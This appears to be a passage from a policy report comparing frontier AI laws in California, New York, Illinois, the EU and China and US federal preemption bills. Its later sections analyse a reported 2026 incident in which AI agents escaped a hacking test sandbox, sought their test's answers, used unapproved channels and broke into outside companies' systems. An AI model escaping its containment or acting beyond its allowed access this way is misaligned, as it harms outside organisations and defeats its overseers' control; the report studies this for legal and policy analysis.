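- whether a company can tell before training or releasing a model that the law will cover it
- how simple the definition is to apply
- whether outsiders can check who is covered

Several of these aims favour keeping a count of operations, even though it is a weak guide to what a model can do. The Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) warns that a definition burdens relatively harmless models if it is too broad and would miss models that deserve attention if it is too narrow.

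Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) argues that the law "lacks updateability" because the department can only recommend changes. The criticism is mainly a warning to Congress, because California's legislature passes hundreds of bills a year and a recommendation has a realistic chance of becoming law within months.

A more serious limit is that the required review covers who must obey the law but not what they must report. The department does not have to reconsider the definitions of "catastrophic risk" or "critical safety incident", so the gap on stolen weights could remain after every review. Regulators in New York and Illinois can recommend changes to any part of their acts, but their first reports are due in January 2028 and January 2029.

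Updating one state's law would also make the three laws less alike. If California lowered its threshold to 10^25 operations, New York and Illinois would keep 10^26 until their own legislatures changed it. A company might then have to publish a safety framework for a model in California but not in the other two states.

### California's other AI laws

SB 53 is one of many AI laws in California. SB 243, a 2025 law on companion chatbots, requires operators to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts and to remind children regularly that they are talking to a machine. AB 2013 requires developers of generative AI to publish information about their training data. According to a summary on the news site CalMatters, this requirement began by January 2026 and covers systems released since the start of 2022.

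These laws apply to companies that SB 53 does not cover. A small firm with a companion app built on someone else's model has duties under SB 243 but none under SB 53. A frontier developer that offers its own companion character may have to follow all three laws, but they require different things, so they are unlikely to conflict.

Newsom added further narrow rules in 2026. He signed 13 bills on children and technology on 10 September, and *California's nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) announced new protections for workers at the end of the month.

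Even a large collection of narrow laws leaves gaps. Suppose a delivery company uses an AI agent to route medicine to hospitals, and three patients die because the agent sends insulin to the wrong city. SB 53 puts its duties on the model's developer, and three deaths fall far below its definition of a catastrophe. Companion chatbot laws would not cover the delivery company, and disclosure of the model's training data would not have prevented the deaths. The families could sue for negligence, but no frontier or chatbot rule would have required the delivery company to test the agent beforehand.

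Howell (2026), in *Should We Regulate Frontier AI or the Sectors Using It?*, similarly argues that managing risks in the industries that use AI matters as much as managing the risks of frontier models, and that developers should not have to do it alone. She is right that a developer cannot foresee how every hospital or bank will use its model. But hospitals and banks cannot easily detect a dangerous ability inside a model, so rules for one group do not remove the need for rules for the other.

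### A national standard or a patchwork

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) concludes that California, New York and Illinois have created a "de facto national compliance standard", since frontier developers will operate in all three states. CSIS also sees signs of an emerging consensus and points to similar bills in Michigan and Massachusetts.

*Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes "an emerging patchwork of state-specific AI laws". In *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, an article for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) calls such patchworks costly, confusing and self-defeating, and wants one federal statute to displace state laws.

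The first description fits the frontier laws better for now. The states use the same thresholds and nearly the same definitions, and only a few wealthy companies have to file the extra forms. The complaint about a patchwork is stronger for smaller companies, because they must work out which of the many state laws on chatbots, hiring and deepfakes apply to them.

However, the model Illinois copied was still largely untested. Pritzker signed the Illinois act six months after SB 53 took effect, before California had published its first summary of incidents. Illinois legislators could see that companies could operate under California's law, but they had little evidence that it made anyone safer.

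California may soon end the uniformity among the three states' laws. In 2026, AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic escaped test environments and attacked outside systems. Kuang (2026) reports in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* that Newsom responded on 18 September by ordering officials to draft proposals, including a "kill switch" like the one in the bill he had vetoed. He also asked how the state could require companies to report more kinds of incident.

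The officials published their recommendations two months later. According to *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026), the state would set minimum safety standards itself and require independent testing throughout a model's training, development and release. It could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. It could also limit "recursive self-improvement", in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input.

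Under these proposals, companies would no longer set their own minimum standards, so "trust but verify" would depend much less on trust. California is already preparing for the verification. Newsom has signed SB 813, which sets up a system for independent organisations to assess AI models, and AB 1405, which creates a state register of AI auditors.

The rest needs new legislation. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly when he takes office in January, according to Newsroom America's *Leaders Back Newsom's AI Safety Framework as Becerra Vows Action in January* (2026). KQED's *Newsom Plans Executive Order to Fast-Track AI Safety Laws* (2026) reports that Newsom also plans an order in December so agencies can start preparing before the bills pass. If they pass, a frontier developer will face much heavier duties in California than in New York or Illinois, at least until those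 states decide whether to copy California again.

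## Proposals for one US federal law

Congress could stop frontier AI rules from diverging between states by passing a federal law that overrides state rules. It had not done so by early December 2026, although members of both parties had drafted bills.

### What existing federal law covers

Federal agencies already regulate many uses of AI under laws that Congress wrote without AI in mind. The FDA reviews software that looks for tumours in medical scans because it is a medical device. A lender that refuses credit must give the applicant its reasons, whether a person or a model made the decision. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration collects crash reports on self-driving cars and can order recalls. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, accused the pharmacy chain Rite Aid of using facial recognition that wrongly flagged customers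 as shoplifters. In December 2023, the FTC barred the company from using the technology for surveillance for five years.

These laws apply to a new AI product as soon as it appears, but they require a product, a transaction or an injured customer. A developer that trains a model and uses it only inside the company may have none of these. No agency clearly has the power to make that developer test whether the model could help somebody build a weapon, or to stop the company from using a model that evades its controls. President Biden's order, since revoked, required developers to submit safety reports. Officials had no better statute to base this on than the Defense Production Act, so they stretched that 1950 law on industrial supplies for national defence to cover it.

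Federal testing of frontier models is voluntary. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), tests models with the developers' agreement. In early June 2026, President Trump signed an order setting up voluntary reviews of new frontier models by federal agencies (Roll Call, 2026).

In *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation* (Lorica, 2026), the technology writer Ben Lorica is cautious about new regulation and by default favours governing AI applications through each sector's existing laws. But he would also support requiring developers to watch for unauthorised activity by their agents and to report serious incidents involving internal models. He therefore sees a gap in sector laws, which impose neither duty on developers in general.

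### Floors and ceilings

Preemption can set a minimum or a maximum, which lawyers call a floor or a ceiling. The federal minimum wage is a floor, because a state may require employers to pay more but not less. Federal law on medical devices is mostly a ceiling, because states generally may not add their own safety requirements.

Illinois will require large frontier developers to have a yearly outside audit starting in January 2028. Suppose Congress passed a law requiring an audit every two years. If the law set a floor, Illinois could keep its yearly audit, and developers in California, which requires no audit, would need one every two years. If it set a ceiling, Illinois could no longer enforce the yearly audit, even if its officials found two years too long for an industry that replaces its models every few months.

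A moratorium on state AI laws sets no federal rule, so it would remove the Illinois audit requirement without replacing it.

### Attempts to displace state laws since 2025

Republicans in Congress first tried a moratorium in their 2025 budget bill, which would have discouraged or blocked states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, forced a vote on removing the moratorium, and the Senate removed it on 1 July 2025 by 99 votes to 1 (Broadband Breakfast, *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft*). That November, Republican lawmakers were again seeking support for preemption, according to *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025). They hoped to add it to the annual defence bill, but Congress passed that bill without it.

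Trump then acted alone, signing an executive order on 11 December 2025 that directed the Attorney General to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. Under the order, states with laws the administration considered burdensome could also lose some federal broadband money. California had the most at stake, because it had enacted more AI regulations since 2016 than any other state, according to The Markup's *State AI regulation is in the crosshairs of Trump executive order* (2025).

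An executive order can't repeal a state law. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group that has contested each federal move towards preemption since that order, argues that federal agencies can't erase state AI laws either, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). An agency's rules can displace state law, but only if Congress has given the agency the necessary power, and no statute gives an agency general authority over frontier models. The order may have discouraged some legislators, but CSIS notes that states went on enacting AI laws.

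In 2026, members of Congress began to pair preemption of state AI laws with federal duties. Roll Call (2026) reported that a Senate draft from March combined a duty of care for chatbot developers with the repeal of Section 230, the law that shields online platforms from liability for what users post. On 4 June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published the 269-page Great American Artificial Intelligence Act as a discussion draft. It covered frontier safety, fraud, research funding and layoffs caused by AI. For three years, it would have displaced state laws on the development of AI models.

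How people judge that clause depends heavily on what they compare it with. PYMNTS's *Draft AI Legislation Seeks to Plot a Path Around Political Opposition* (2026), summarising a law firm's analysis, calls the preemption narrow because it left alone most rules for companies that merely use AI. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a research group, calls the preemption sweeping in *Congress Should Do Something* (2026). He considered the draft the best federal framework for frontier safety yet proposed, but thought the preemption made it harmful on balance as written.

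Seven weeks later, Obernolte and Trahan introduced the frontier safety part as a separate 74-page bill. This fits what happened in Canada and Colorado, where each extra subject in a broad bill brought its own opponents.

### The FRONTIER Act

The *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925, 2026), a U.S. House bill, uses the same computation threshold as the state laws and adds duties in three tiers, based on revenue and spending over the previous three years.

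| Developer | Who qualifies | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report with each new model; report safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Large frontier | Also has revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in spending on AI development | Publish and follow a safety framework; hire an outside auditor every year; register; report on the risks of internal use every three months |
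| Very large frontier | Also has revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in spending on AI development | Hire a licensed organisation to judge whether its safeguards are adequate, at least every six months |

The bill partly adopts Ball and Ramakrishnan's idea of regulating companies by their research spending. It would put a young company that relies on investors' money in the "large" tier much sooner than the state laws would. But a laboratory that spent $5 billion on AI and sold almost nothing would still have only the basic duties.

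The bill would also close two gaps in the state laws. Developers would have to report the theft of a model's weights, or a loss of control over a model, even if nobody was hurt. Smaller frontier developers could be fined for breaking the reporting rules. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation for each day it continues.

A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would write minimum requirements for safety frameworks and review them every year. Companies would have less freedom to choose their own standards than under California's SB 53. The Under Secretary would also license the organisations that assess very large developers. These organisations would judge whether a company's promises were good enough, whereas an Illinois auditor mainly checks that the company has kept them.

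Assessors would judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, but no accepted method exists for weighing, say, faster drug discovery against a small chance of mass casualties. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), an American think tank, said the audits and risk evaluations in another blueprint for federal regulation also relied on methods that "do not yet exist". Another concern is that the developer would hire and pay its own assessor. Lorica points out that banks used to pay the agencies that rated their mortgage securities, and that those agencies often gave shaky products top grades. The bill requires assessors to be independent of the AI industry, and the Under Secretary could revoke their licences. But it would protect them from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe, which removes one reason to be careful.

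In an emergency, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order could last 45 days and a final order 90 days. The Secretary could renew a final order only after making a new finding based on current facts. A company that disobeyed could face a fine of $10 million a day, and anyone who wilfully disobeyed could go to prison for up to ten years. The company could request a hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order.

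The Under Secretary could raise the thresholds for computation, revenue and spending, but not lower them. If developers learned to build dangerous models with less computation, Congress would have to pass a new law to cover those models.

### Which state laws the FRONTIER Act would displace

The bill would bar states from setting stricter rules than the federal ones on three subjects: disclosing catastrophic risks, outside audits and evaluations, and reporting incidents. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) names the California, New York and Illinois frontier AI laws as the bill's targets. States could still protect children, regulate businesses that use AI and enforce general laws such as those on fraud. They would lose much of their power to write frontier rules, but their attorneys general could sue developers under the federal act.

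Compared with the June draft, the bill displaces fewer state laws but has no three-year limit. Its wording also leaves some odd results:

- It prevents states from imposing these duties on any AI developer, including those below 10^26 operations, which have no duties under the federal act. If smaller developers became dangerous, California could no longer require them to report catastrophic risks.
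- It bars "new substantive obligations" without defining "new". A company could argue that this covers SB 53, as the sponsors intend, while California could reply that duties in force since January 2026 are not new.
- It would block the independent testing that California's officials now propose, but might not block their plans for minimum safety standards or a power to shut a model down. Neither clearly falls within the three subjects.

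The last result would be perverse if courts accepted it, because California could order a company to shut down a model but could not require an outside test beforehand.

### Senator Cantwell's framework

Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, published six principles on 7 October 2026. According to the committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026), NIST would set safety standards for AI systems that could cause catastrophic harm. The standards would cover weapons, cyberattacks, loss of human control and agents that escape test environments. No developer could release a covered model until an independent audit confirmed that it met the standards.

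The developer would have to wait if auditors or standards were late, as under Europe's law on engineered crops. Under the FRONTIER Act, a company could normally release its model on time.

Cantwell's framework is also broader, with protections for children, training for workers and human oversight of important decisions about people. An aide told Roll Call that it could become more than one bill and that negotiations would settle how to enforce it, possibly with civil or criminal penalties (*Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework*, Roll Call, 2026). Leaving enforcement unsettled is a large omission, because NIST writes standards and has little experience of punishing companies that ignore them. None of the framework's six principles covers preemption, so it leaves open whether states could go further.

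### Where the proposals stand in December 2026

Congress has not enacted the FRONTIER Act. The House referred it to two committees on 23 July, the day it was introduced, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Any bill that has not become law when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced. Cantwell published her principles without legislative text.

Senate leaders also tried to write their own bill. John Thune, the Republican majority leader, negotiated with Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Their draft would have required developers to design models with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. It would also have let the government block unsafe models and would have overridden state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). The senators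 had not agreed on who would run the safety tests. The talks had stalled by 29 September, as Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*.

The president is another obstacle. Thune said guardrails for frontier models made sense to him, but Trump saw no role for Congress, according to *Thune sees role for Congress on AI — Trump does not* (Kight, Nichols and Santaliz, 2026). That was a change from Trump's December 2025 order, which called for national legislation.

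The annual defence bill could carry some AI provisions, but Congress had not finished it by early December. In June, Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to keep humans in charge of the use of lethal force, according to *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026). Other senators sought an AI exemption from antitrust law, which can restrict cooperation between competitors, according to *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026). Neither proposal would require frontier developers to assess catastrophic risks.

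### Would one federal law cure the patchwork?

Londono, who wants one federal statute to displace state laws, is right that a federal minimum standard would not produce uniform rules, because states could exceed it. But the FRONTIER Act would replace state laws on frontier AI, which are already nearly uniform, and leave in place most of the state rules on chatbots, hiring and deepfakes that trouble smaller companies.

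The case for a uniform federal law will strengthen if California adopts its own safety standards and other states write different ones. A developer usually trains one model for the whole country, and two states could demand incompatible safeguards. That has not happened yet, and Congress could wait to see whether it does. States can also reduce the burden on developers themselves by copying one another's rules or accepting the same reports.

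Expertise is a better argument for federal law. OpenAI wants the federal government to lead the testing of the most advanced models because no state can fully match its technical resources and access. This is convincing for nuclear and biological weapons, where testers may need classified information. But Congress could create federal tests without stopping Illinois from requiring an audit. OpenAI also has an interest in dealing with one regulator instead of several.

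But defenders of state laws point out that three states enacted frontier laws between September 2025 and July 2026, while Congress enacted none. State laws also gave Congress a model. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* found that the safety frameworks in the June draft closely tracked those in the state laws. The FRONTIER Act has the same 72-hour deadline as the New York and Illinois laws, and a yearly audit like the one in Illinois.

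The claim that states produce evidence is less well supported for now. Their laws are so alike that comparing them would reveal little about which duties work, and California's first public summaries of incidents are not due until 1 January 2027. If Congress displaced the state laws soon afterwards, it would end the experiment just as the first results arrived. The first federal summary under the bill would be due a year later.

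### If preemption comes before the federal standard

The FRONTIER Act sets no start date for its preemption clause, so states would lose their powers on the day the bill became law. Most federal duties would begin later. The table assumes that Congress passes the same text again and it becomes law on 1 March 2027.

| Date | What changes |
|---|---|
| 1 March 2027 | States can no longer enforce the displaced duties. The Secretary of Commerce can issue emergency orders, and developers must publish a report with each new model |
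| 28 August 2027 | Deadline for the federal incident reporting system and the minimum requirements for safety frameworks |
| 1 March 2028 | Large developers must have a federal safety framework and hire an auditor |
| A year after Commerce licenses the first assessor | Very large developers must have hired an assessor |

For up to six months, developers might not have to report a stolen model to any official unless it put lives in immediate danger. For a year, no frontier law would require them to follow the safety frameworks they had already published in California. The FTC could still act against a company that deceived its customers, but that is a different duty and much harder to apply to a model that no one outside the company has used.

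The wait for independent assessments could be longer, because the bill sets a deadline for writing the licensing rules but not for licensing any organisation. If no organisation qualified, the duty would never begin. The EU similarly postponed its high-risk duties because standards were late, but it did not cancel national protections while it waited for them. The American bill also contains no general budget for the new office. Its fees would cover only the cost of registering developers, so Congress would have to fund the rest separately.

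Americans for Responsible Innovation would let states keep full authority until Congress has enacted and implemented a strong federal framework. Congress could do this by making each part of the preemption clause take effect only when the matching federal duty does. Illinois would then keep its audit requirement until federal audits began. Companies would have to prepare for the federal system while obeying state laws, but the bill's duties are similar enough to the states' that much of the work would count towards both.

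## An AI agent that broke into another company's systems, under each regime

In July 2026, AI agents escaped from a test at OpenAI and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had told them to. Most AI laws regulate products that companies offer to the public, so it was unclear which of them applied to an accident that began inside a laboratory.

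OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack. In its first account, it said it had switched off the safeguards that normally block dangerous cyber activity to see the most the models could do (OpenAI, 2026). It had also tried to isolate them from the internet. The agents found a way out and went looking for the answers to their test, which they inferred Hugging Face might have. They carried out about 17,000 actions in under two days, according to *AI Gone Rogue*, a briefing from the law firm Ballard Spahr (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026).

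Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, according to the company's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's flagship model, also took part. The agents obtained a limited amount of private data. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI publicly identified its own models as the cause five days later. Anthropic then reviewed its own tests and found that Claude models had entered the systems of three organisations, two of which had not noticed.

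The table shows how each law applied to the Hugging Face break-in. The row on China assumes a similar accident at a Chinese developer.

| Law | Did it cover the incident? | In force in July 2026? | Who had to report? | Possible penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Disputed, because the Act exempts some research | Yes, but the Commission could not yet impose fines | The developer, if the incident counted as serious | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover |
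| California's SB 53 | It covered OpenAI, but probably not this kind of incident | Yes | Nobody, according to a state official | Up to $1 million, but only for breaching another duty |
| New York and Illinois frontier laws | Same definition as California's | No, they start in January 2027 | Nobody | None |
| China's AI rules | Probably not, if the developer used the model only internally | Yes | Nobody | None |
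| US computer-crime law | Only if a person had the required intent | Yes | Nobody | Prosecution and damages |

The other regimes would have added little, because Canada has no AI statute, Colorado's new act had not taken effect, and South Korea had suspended most fines.

### Why the AI Act covers agents without naming them

The AI Act has no legal category called "agent". It defines an AI system as a machine-based system that works with "varying levels of autonomy" and produces outputs that can influence "physical or virtual environments". An agent that sends an email or changes a database influences a virtual environment. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) compares agents with each part of the definition and concludes that they meet all of it. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* agrees, and adds that most agents also contain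 a general-purpose model.

The Act therefore regulates both the agent and the model inside it, and a different company may be responsible for each. Suppose a start-up builds a recruitment agent on one of OpenAI's models. As the model provider, OpenAI has the Act's documentation and copyright duties. If the model poses systemic risk, OpenAI must also evaluate it, report serious incidents and protect it from attackers, as Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act enforcement starts with AI lab security requests* explains.

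The start-up is the system provider. It must design the agent so that applicants know they are dealing with AI, and it may not sell an agent that manipulates people in harmful ways. From December 2027, it must also meet the Act's duties for high-risk systems, because recruitment is on the Act's list of high-risk uses.

OpenAI had built both the model and the agent involved in the July incident. A hacking test is not on the EU's high-risk list, so the rules for high-risk systems would have made little difference even if the EU had not postponed them. The duties on models with systemic risk are more relevant. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists loss of control and cyberattacks among the dangers that developers of these models must address.

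OpenAI's duty to report is less certain. The Act's definition of a serious incident covers deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. Taking a limited amount of private data from a company probably would not qualify, unless the data concerned identifiable people and the Commission treated the theft as a breach of their rights.

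OpenAI's duties had applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not investigate or fine developers until 2 August 2026, as Tech Policy Press' *Brussels gains new AI Act enforcement powers as autonomous AI tests regulators* notes. The break-in happened about three weeks before that date. OpenAI could object to a fine for conduct that ended before the Commission could impose one. The Commission would have a stronger case if OpenAI's risk assessments were still inadequate in August 2026.

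### Does the research exemption cover a test that escapes?

*Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices*, a 2025 analysis, examines two research exceptions in the Act. One covers AI that a developer builds and uses only for science. The other covers product research, testing and development before the product reaches the market, and is the more obvious defence for OpenAI and Anthropic.

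Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that some lawyers argue this exemption puts the July tests outside the Act. The argument is strongest for OpenAI's research model, which the company kept inside its laboratory and never planned to sell. It is weaker for GPT-5.6 Sol, because OpenAI already had duties for that model as a product.

The exemption does not normally protect testing in real-world conditions. *EU AI Act research exemptions under scrutiny*, an article about medical AI, describes the boundary as blurred. A purely technical check in a hospital may still count as development, while a trial with a clinical purpose may fall under the Act. OpenAI's agents affected the real world, but the company had planned a closed test. A court would have to decide whether an accident can turn a closed test into real-world testing.

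The Commission may avoid this problem by focusing on what OpenAI did before the test. People familiar with the case told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. This is the better argument, because the Act requires developers to evaluate their most dangerous models, and it would be odd if they had no duty to do so safely.

The Court of Justice read an exemption narrowly in the 2018 gene-editing case, and it could do the same for AI tests that endanger outsiders. But that ruling came three years after the original challenge, and the models involved in the July incident will be out of date in three years.

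### The Commission's questions to OpenAI and Anthropic

The AI Office began using its new powers in the autumn. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, told the Act's scientific advisers on 9 October that the office had sent its first requests for information to developers of the most advanced models around the world. The office asked about outside evaluations, the monitoring of how models are used, and security, including whether developers run models in environments the models cannot break out of.

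Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) named OpenAI and Anthropic as targets of the inquiry. Both had already provided documents voluntarily, but the office considered these insufficient.

On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, a story Reuters also carried. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the investigations could open in December or slip to January. The Commission's spokesperson confirmed only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. The Commission also wanted to know whether the agents had affected any organisations in the EU.

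The EU has therefore made modest use of its framework. Within about eleven weeks of OpenAI's disclosure, it asked two American companies for evidence about laboratory accidents, without passing a new law on agents. The Commission has not yet found that either company broke the Act, and the research exemption could still defeat its case.

### California's definition of a critical safety incident

California's SB 53 already applied to large frontier developers when the break-in happened, having taken effect in January, but its definition of a "critical safety incident" was a problem. Three of the four categories require actual harm, ranging from an injury to a catastrophe, and the break-in hurt nobody.

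The remaining category concerns a model that deceives its own developer. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, divide it into three conditions and consider how the Hugging Face incident fits each one:

- The model must use deceptive techniques to escape its developer's controls or monitoring. OpenAI's agents got round their restrictions, but they may simply have tried every available way to complete the task without hiding what they did.
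- This must happen outside an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior". OpenAI's evaluation was designed to measure hacking ability on set tasks. As far as Arnold and Llerena knew, OpenAI had not designed it to provoke an attack on a real company.
- The incident must show a materially higher risk of catastrophe. This is the hardest condition to meet, because the losses were limited and a long way from 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

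OpenAI's later account provides some evidence for the first and last conditions, deception and increased risk. It describes agents communicating through channels the company had not approved, and calls the incident a "warning shot" for the world. But agents can use unapproved channels without deceiving anyone, and a warning about future models may not prove that this incident increased the risk.

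KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* interprets the evaluation condition more broadly and concludes that the law expressly excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena's narrower reading is closer to the text, because testing whether a model can hack is different from testing whether it will deceive its developer.

At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at California's Office of Emergency Services, said the hack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under SB 53, according to the news site Mission Local. The gap is in the law's definitions, and New York and Illinois have copied it.

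Under this definition, officials would also need to know what the agents did, and perhaps why, before they could decide whether the incident involved deception, but a mandatory report is supposed to provide that information. Even when a report is mandatory, California requires little more than a date and a short summary, and the report goes to the state rather than the public.

Arnold and Llerena would require reports of unexpected events that reveal dangerous abilities or security failures, even when nobody is hurt. They would also let regulators update the list of reportable events, request more detail and receive periodic reports on models that companies use internally. This would suit incidents like this one, because a company could send a short notice while it dealt with the emergency and a full account later.

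The attorney general could still seek a penalty if OpenAI had broken a promise in its published safety framework. OpenAI now wants California to strengthen SB 53, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

Lawmakers in Washington nearly made the same mistake. On 23 July, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, citing the Hugging Face break-in as an example of the danger. But *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* points out that the bill would require developers to report incidents only if they happened outside "red-teaming or other structured testing". The draft predated OpenAI's disclosure by eight days, which probably explains why the reporting rule doesn't fit the incident the bill's sponsors cited.

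### An internal test in China

China's binding AI rules would probably not apply to a similar accident at a Chinese developer, because they do not cover purely internal models. The May 2026 Opinions on agents are only guidance. The developer would therefore have no duty to register a research prototype, assess its security or report its escape.

If the developer had also tested a model it already sold, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.6 Sol, Chinese officials could question the developer about the public version and use their broad discretion to suspend the service. General laws on hacking and cybersecurity could apply whether or not any of the tested models were on sale.

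However, officials first have to learn about the accident, and two of the organisations that Anthropic's models entered had noticed nothing. A government that relies on victims to report break-ins could miss similar ones, whether it regulates AI through narrow rules or one broad law.

### Hacking without a human hacker

General computer-crime laws applied to OpenAI from the start because they cover anyone who breaks into a computer, but legislators wrote them with human hackers in mind. The main US statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), punishes people who intentionally access a protected computer without permission. Mondaq's *When AI becomes the hacker* notes that nobody at OpenAI intended to hack Hugging Face.

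Cohen and colleagues suggest that prosecutors could use a provision on people who intentionally access a computer and "recklessly" cause damage. They argue that it could be reckless to switch off a capable hacking model's safeguards while leaving it any connection to the outside world. But recklessness is enough only for the damage under this provision. The access must still be intentional, and OpenAI had tried to keep its agents off the internet.

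They cite two precedents. In *United States v. Morris* (1991), an appeals court upheld the conviction of a man whose self-copying program spread through university, government and military computers without further instructions from him. In *Bowen v. Porsche Cars* (2021), a court found that the plaintiff had adequately alleged intent after a remote software update caused unintended damage to a car. Neither case settles the question, because both involved people who deliberately sent software to other people's computers, which OpenAI had not done.

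The company's own account could help a prosecutor more. In late May, about six weeks before the break-in, an internal team noticed an agent getting unauthorised internet access. Security staff dealt with related problems in early July, but the leaders responsible did not understand how significant the earlier behaviour was, and the tests resumed. A court might consider this reckless, although the evidence would not prove that anyone intended to enter Hugging Face's systems.

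English law has a similar difficulty. HSF Kramer's *When an AI agent escapes the sandbox* (2026) explains that the main offence in the Computer Misuse Act 1990 requires "intent to secure access" to a program or data. Because of this requirement, according to Mishcon de Reya's *OpenAI's autonomous AI intrusion into Hugging Face*, it may not be an offence to release a system recklessly or negligently, even if that system then causes a serious cyberattack.

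Negligence may be a better basis for a civil claim, because the claimant would only have to show that OpenAI failed to take reasonable care and caused harm. But the victim normally has to be willing to sue, and Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, publicly thanked OpenAI for its collaboration after the incident.

The nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI in California on 29 September, arguing that the company was responsible for its agents' conduct (Lotz, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (2026)). The claim relies on the state's computer-crime law, which covers someone who "knowingly" accesses a system without permission. It also relies on a provision, in force since January, that bars companies from arguing in their defense that their AI caused the harm autonomously (Bot Mutiny, *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging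 Face Breach* (2026)).

California kept its general law and layered on a narrow rule to stop AI developers from using one particular excuse. The nonprofit must still prove that OpenAI acted knowingly, which will be hard. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

California sued OpenAI over the attack in November, and the company complained that the lawsuit appeared to single it out (Stanciuc, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents*). Claimants could sue immediately under general law, but as in the Aereo copyright case, how far that law reaches will remain uncertain until the courts decide.

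### Nine kinds of agent and the other laws that apply to them

Most agents will never attack another company, but several laws can still apply to what they do. Nannini and colleagues sort agents into nine categories by how companies use them. An agent's legal position depends on its field, what it does to outside systems and whose rights it affects. The table shows five of these categories.

| Kind of agent | Typical task | Laws that may apply |
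|---|---|---|
| Customer service | Answers a complaint and issues a refund | AI Act duty to disclose AI; data protection law; the Digital Services Act if it operates on an online platform |
| Recruitment | Ranks applicants and arranges interviews | AI Act high-risk duties; data protection rules on automated decisions |
| Coding | Writes, tests and installs software | AI Act duty to disclose AI; the Cyber Resilience Act if the code goes into a digital product |
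| Finance | Checks an invoice and pays it | Data protection law; AI Act high-risk duties if it assesses whether a person can borrow; investment law if it gives investment advice |
| Sales | Writes personalised messages and manages advertisements | AI Act duties to disclose AI and mark synthetic content; data protection, platform and electronic privacy laws |

A small change in an agent's task can therefore change its legal position. A finance agent that only pays suppliers may avoid the high-risk rules, but it could fall under them if the company lets it decide which customers get loans.

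Nannini and colleagues consider the AI Act alongside eight other EU instruments, although few agents would fall under all nine. The AI Act is comprehensive, but it has not replaced the other laws, so a company that builds agents can face the sort of accumulation of rules that Ruhl and Salzman described.

The provider's main task, in their view, is to list every outside action the agent can take, the data it uses, the systems it connects to and the people it affects. This is sensible advice for an ordinary product, but it would have helped less in July, because OpenAI's agents reached systems nobody had planned to connect them to.

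They also warn about behavioural drift, in which an agent's conduct changes while people use it. For example, a recruitment agent that remembers which candidates managers accepted might gradually start to favour people from two universities. The AI Act lets a provider plan for some adaptation, but an unforeseen change that affects compliance may count as a "substantial modification" and require a fresh assessment.

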